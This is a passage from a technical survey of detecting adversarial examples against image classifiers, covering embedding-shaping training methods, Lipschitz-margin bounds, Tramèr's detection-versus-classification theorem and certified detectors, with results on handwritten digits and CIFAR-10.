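The defences above mostly use the classifier's embeddings as they are. Pang and colleagues instead changed how the classifier learns them. Ordinary training only requires high confidence in the correct class. Their method also encourages equal confidence in all the wrong classes, which confines each class's clean embeddings to a thin set of points where the wrong classes' logits are equal. The detector uses the kernel density score, so it accepts only embeddings close to those sets.

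The argument for the method is geometric. The shortest path out of a class usually moves the embedding towards one wrong class more than the others, which takes it away from the thin set and makes it detectable. To stay near the set, the attacker has to move the embedding to the point where all the classes tie. This takes a larger change, and a ten-class network's confidence at that point is only 10%, which is itself suspicious. But the detector receives only the finished image, so the embedding can leave the thin set on the way, as long as it ends up close to the thin set of the target class. The method should therefore make attacks harder, but it does not rule them out.

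Against attacks that ignored the detector, the new training helped most where kernel density had worked poorly. On CIFAR-10, the kernel-density detector's AUC rose from 75.4% to 91.8% for a high-confidence version of the CW attack and from 95.3% to 98.2% for the standard version. It fell slightly for FGSM, from 99.7% to 98.0%. The classifier's error rate on clean images stayed at about 7%.

Pang and colleagues also ran the attack that Carlini and Wagner designed against kernel-density detection. The table shows the average root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the 0-to-255 scale, and the percentage of attacked images whose density stayed below that of the median training image.

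| Dataset and training | Size of change | Failed to reach median density |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 17.12 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits, new method | 31.59 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.26 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, new method | 3.89 | 12 |

The attacker had to change CIFAR-10 images about three times as much, which is a real gain for the defender. The two image-based detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked had increased the required change on that dataset by less than 5%. Still, 88% of the attacker's images reached the median density, and some of the other 12% might also have passed, since a detector with few false alarms has to accept many clean images below the median.

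Pang and colleagues say the noise in the attacked images is so obvious that a person could easily filter those images out. This is plausible for the digits but less so for CIFAR-10. Researchers generally consider changes of up to 8/255 hard to notice, and the average change here, 3.89/255, is less than half of that. However, a few large changes can be more visible than many small ones.

The defence's designers ran this test themselves, again on a fixed detector. They tried other attacks that took account of the new training method and found them less effective than the one in the table. Bryniarski and colleagues' results with trapdoors are a reason for caution, because a better way of fooling the classifier while evading the detector raised the attack's success rate from a reported 2% to 100%.

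Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, plotted a network's representations of handwritten digits in two dimensions. Before they applied their training method, adversarial images formed a cluster for each predicted label, and each cluster overlapped with the clean images that had the same label. They argue that this overlap makes detection from the representations nearly impossible.

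A two-dimensional plot alone cannot support such a strong conclusion. The network in this demonstration was also unusual, because Joe and colleagues had trained it to cluster each class's representations around a fixed point in ten dimensions. Attacked images that reached the same point would overlap with clean ones. A 2,048-dimensional embedding leaves more room for attacked and clean images to differ, and Gorbett and Blanchard found such differences on CIFAR-10 with a linear SVM. The plot is consistent with Su and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks land near a class mean when classes are compact.

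Joe and colleagues trained the network to put adversarial images in a cluster of their own. They then measured how often an attacker who knew everything about the defence could both fool the classifier and pass the detector. They report that, across seven attacks and four ways of measuring the size of the change to an image, their method lowered the attacker's worst-case success rate by up to 45% on handwritten digits and 27% on CIFAR-10, compared with earlier detectors.

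If these gains hold up against stronger attacks, a classifier can learn embeddings in which evasive attacks are harder to find. This differs from finding a boundary in an ordinary classifier's embeddings, because the network has trained on attacked images and adjusted its embeddings to separate them from clean ones. The plotted clusters after training come from attacks on handwritten digits, and a clear gap between them does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who aims directly for the clean side.

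## Theory: how hard robust detection is

A linear detector computes w·h(x) + b, which has the same form as a logit. Appending w and b to the classifier's last layer combines the classifier and detector into one network with K + 1 outputs, all linear in the same embedding. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a network trained this way from the start, with one additional class for adversarial images. A detector fitted to a classifier that is already trained still depends on the pixels through the same layers as the logits, so small pixel changes can move its score too.

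To get an adversarial image accepted, an attacker has to raise a wrong logit above the right one while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. A small pixel change δ changes the gap between the two logits by about g·δ and the score by about a·δ, where g = Gᵀ(w_j − w_y), a = Gᵀw and G is the Jacobian of the embedding. The attacker can step along the component of g orthogonal to a, which leaves the score unchanged and raises the gap by ‖g‖ sin θ per unit of L2 change, where θ is the angle between g and a. As long as the linear approximation holds, keeping the score fixed therefore multiplies the required change by 1/sin θ, an increase of 15% at 60 degrees and 100% at 30 degrees.

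Only a very small θ would make evasion difficult, and a single hyperplane can hardly keep θ that small for every attack. In a two-class network, for example, opposite attacks push the embedding in opposite directions. If the Jacobians are similar, a detector at 30 degrees to one attack is at about 150 degrees to the other, so an ordinary attack in the second direction lowers the detector's score.

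### What a margin guarantees

Suppose the embedding never moves by more than L times the change in the image:

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of h. An embedding at distance m from the detector's hyperplane has to move at least m to cross it, so the image has to change by at least m/L. Any smaller change leaves the detector's decision unchanged.

With illustrative values of m = 10 and L = 50, the decision withstands L2 changes of up to 0.2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74. Withstanding all such changes with the same margin would require an L of at most about 5.7. Multiplying every embedding by ten would multiply both m and L by ten and leave the guarantee unchanged, so the width of a gap in embedding space can't establish robustness unless L is also known.

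Experiments with oblivious attacks provide only a lower limit on L, while a guarantee requires an upper limit. Suppose an attack changes an image by 0.5 and moves its embedding from 10 units on the clean side to 15 units on the flagged side. The embedding has moved at least 25 units, so L is at least 50. The attacked image's margin of 15 therefore guarantees that it stays flagged under further changes of at most 0.3. The guarantee could never reach 0.5, because the unflagged original is only that far away. A wide gap produced by a tiny change is thus a sign that the embedding is easy to move.

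The bound also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch every adversarial image within the perturbation budget. A margin around a clean image only prevents false alarms after small changes, and a margin around an attacked image only ensures that slight variations of it are still flagged.

One can compute an upper limit on L for an ordinary network, but *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such limits vacuous, meaning too large to guarantee anything useful. Networks designed to have a small L are less accurate on clean images.

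### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit that applies to any detector, linear or not. In the paper, "detector" means the whole system, which either labels or rejects each image. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the same label or rejects it. Rejecting the clean version counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything is not robust on any image.

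A detector robust at distance ε provably yields a classifier robust at distance ε/2 on at least as many images, with no loss of clean accuracy. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier outputs the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that image. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean image x with label y, and an attacker changes x to x̂, at a distance of at most ε/2 from x.

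1. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search has something to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted image x′. By the triangle inequality, x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for x′ is also y.

The classifier therefore outputs y in every case. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

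The hard part is searching for an accepted image, which for a neural network is a non-convex optimisation problem over thousands of pixel values. No known efficient method is guaranteed to find such an image whenever one exists. But the search may be fairly easy in practice with a linear detector on an ordinary network. The defender could lower the detector's score by gradient steps, as an adaptive attacker would, and stop at the first accepted image. If the detector were robust, the network would label that image correctly.

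### What published detectors claim

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. He calculated a lower bound on each detector's claimed robust accuracy by subtracting its false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For example, if a detector catches 95% of attacks at a budget of 8/255, flags 1% of clean images and protects a classifier with 5% error, its claimed robust accuracy is at least 89%. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, when the best on CIFAR-10 without extra training data had about 79%.

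For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier somewhat or much better than the best known at the time. The table gives four of his comparisons, in percent.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Claimed, with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Handwritten digits | L2, 4.2 | at least 99 | 72 |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43 | 36 |
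| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
| Statistical test with added noise | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |

Tramèr argues that either these detectors contain an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the claims about them are wrong. He thinks the second is more likely, mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. A more recent detector was tested against adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, but the attack budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could usually replace the image with a real example of another digit, so the reported detection rate can't be close to the worst-case rate.

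The figure of 12 out of 14 depends on treating results against fixed attacks as claims about all attacks, and not every designer intended so broad a claim. A detector can also pass the check without being robust. The results claimed for the statistical test in the last row were weaker than what existing classifiers achieved, so it passed the check, but Hosseini and colleagues evaded it almost every time.

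Classifiers have improved since then, but the boldest claims would still be remarkable. As of April 2026, the best classifier on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. The best listed entry from March 2021 has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. These robust accuracies are measured against the strongest attacks tried so far, so the true values may be lower.

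By the theorem, detectors claimed to be robust at 16/255 should be compared with the leaderboard's best classifier result, 73.71% at 8/255. The claimed 81% at 20/255 for the Mahalanobis detector implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, which would beat that result at a larger budget. Yun and colleagues' 33.7% at 8/255 under an adaptive attack implies only a classifier with 33.7% at 4/255, and many classifiers already exceed that percentage at 8/255.

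The same leaderboard lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. A linear detector adds only one row of weights to such a network. If that row made the system robust at 16/255 on three quarters of images, the search described above would turn the system into a classifier better than any on the list. It would be very surprising if such a row existed, though this argument does not prove that none does.

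### Where the theorem stops

The theorem concerns an attacker who finds the worst image within the budget. It doesn't conflict with Gorbett and Blanchard's near-perfect detection of PGD images, because PGD produces only some of the images an attacker could use. Applying the theorem also requires a false-positive rate and a miss rate, which an AUC alone doesn't fix, so Tramèr left out detectors that reported only an AUC.

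The theorem also allows for problems that have an efficient robust detector but no efficient robust classifier. Researchers have constructed artificial problems in which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, and the theorem does not imply that detection is hard for them. Tramèr doubts that this matters for photographs. The classifier in his construction needs no extra training data, only more computation when it labels an image, and he sees evidence that data, rather than computation, limits robustness. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so more computation during training would help little there.

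More recently, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a defence which computes more after it sees the input, as Tramèr's classifier does, can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. However, their proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools and comes from an analysis of generative tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether extra computation offers a similar advantage on photographs.

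The proof also requires a measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality. The L2 and L∞ distances obey it, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not.

### Detectors with a proof

A certified classifier comes with a method that can prove that no change to a given image within some radius alters its label. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) points out that such proofs can also detect attacks. If an attacked image is within ε of a clean image that the classifier labels differently, no valid proof of radius ε exists for it. A defender who flags every image without a proof therefore catches every successful attack within ε, but also flags some clean images. The paper's classifier of handwritten digits has a provable error below 5.8% for L∞ changes of up to 0.1.

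Tramèr's converse theorem applies when the defender requires a proof only that an image's label stays constant within ε/2, half the attack radius. If a clean image passes this test with the right label, no attacked version within ε of it can pass with a wrong label, because the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both and would need two labels. The half-radius test flags fewer clean images than the full-radius test, but its guarantee covers only clean images that themselves pass with the right label. An attacked version of any other image might pass with a wrong label.

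By this rule, a certified classifier is also a certified detector at twice the radius. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 44.3% at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0. The 0.75 result would give a detector with a guarantee at radius 1.5 for 44.3% of images, but it would reject or mislabel the rest even without an attack.

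Detectors designed for certification do about as well as the theorem predicts. Tramèr cites one from 2021 that achieved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 37% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. A certified classifier achieved 39% and 33% at half those budgets. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) extended the approach by giving the network several rejection outputs instead of one. Adding outputs alone could produce a degenerate model, so they changed the training to make the model use all of them. They report a better balance between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods achieved.

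Zhang and colleagues base their certificate on the lead of the top logit over the runner-up, q. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the logits rather than of the embedding. If an attack changes the label from y to j, the gap z_j − z_y rises from at most −q(x) to at least q(x̂). A difference of two logits can change by at most √2·L times the L2 change in the image, so

q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·‖x̂ − x‖ − q(x).

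The defender doesn't know q(x), but q(x) is never negative, so flagging every image whose lead is below √2·L·ε catches every successful attack within ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, a successful attack can't produce a lead above 0.71. An ordinary network has no such useful limit, so PGD can push an image far inside the wrong class.

The experiment used SortNet, a network built to have L = 1, on CIFAR-10. The baseline in the table flags an image if SortNet's certified radius for it is below ε. Both methods caught every attack, and the table shows the percentage of clean images each one flagged.

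| L2 budget | Zhang and colleagues' test | Certified-radius baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 31.5 | 59.0 |
| 0.5 | 58.5 | 86.0 |
| 1.0 | 95.0 | 100 |

The lower false-positive rates are puzzling, because the two methods should flag the same images when they use the same constants. A certified radius below ε means that q/(√2·L) is below ε, which is also the new test's condition. The baseline column is therefore the safer guide to how many clean images are rejected in exchange for the guarantee. Either way, the detector rejects nearly all clean images at a budget of 1.0, well short of the 1.74 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 can allow.

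For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate obtained by perturbing the incoming image. On a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, their two detectors caught every attack tested, but flagged about 30% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 93% at 0.5. The estimate was high enough for a formal certificate on 62% to 83% of attacks. Checking this requires the clean original, which a defender wouldn't have in practice, so they couldn't tell which images the certificate covered.

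Against an attack that maximized the wrong class's lead, the certified share fell to between 3% and 31%, although the detectors still flagged every attack on CIFAR-10. A more careful estimate of L restored most of the certificates. The attack was not designed to lower the estimate of L, which sets the detector's threshold, so a stronger adaptive attack may exist.

At a budget of 0.5, adversarial training of the VGG16 reduced one detector's false-positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of PGD attacks. Making the classifier more robust thus made detection easier, as Tramèr's link between the two tasks would suggest. Still, for two classes, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that a classifier with a rejection option has a trade-off between robustness and performance on unaltered inputs,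 however the defender chooses what to reject.
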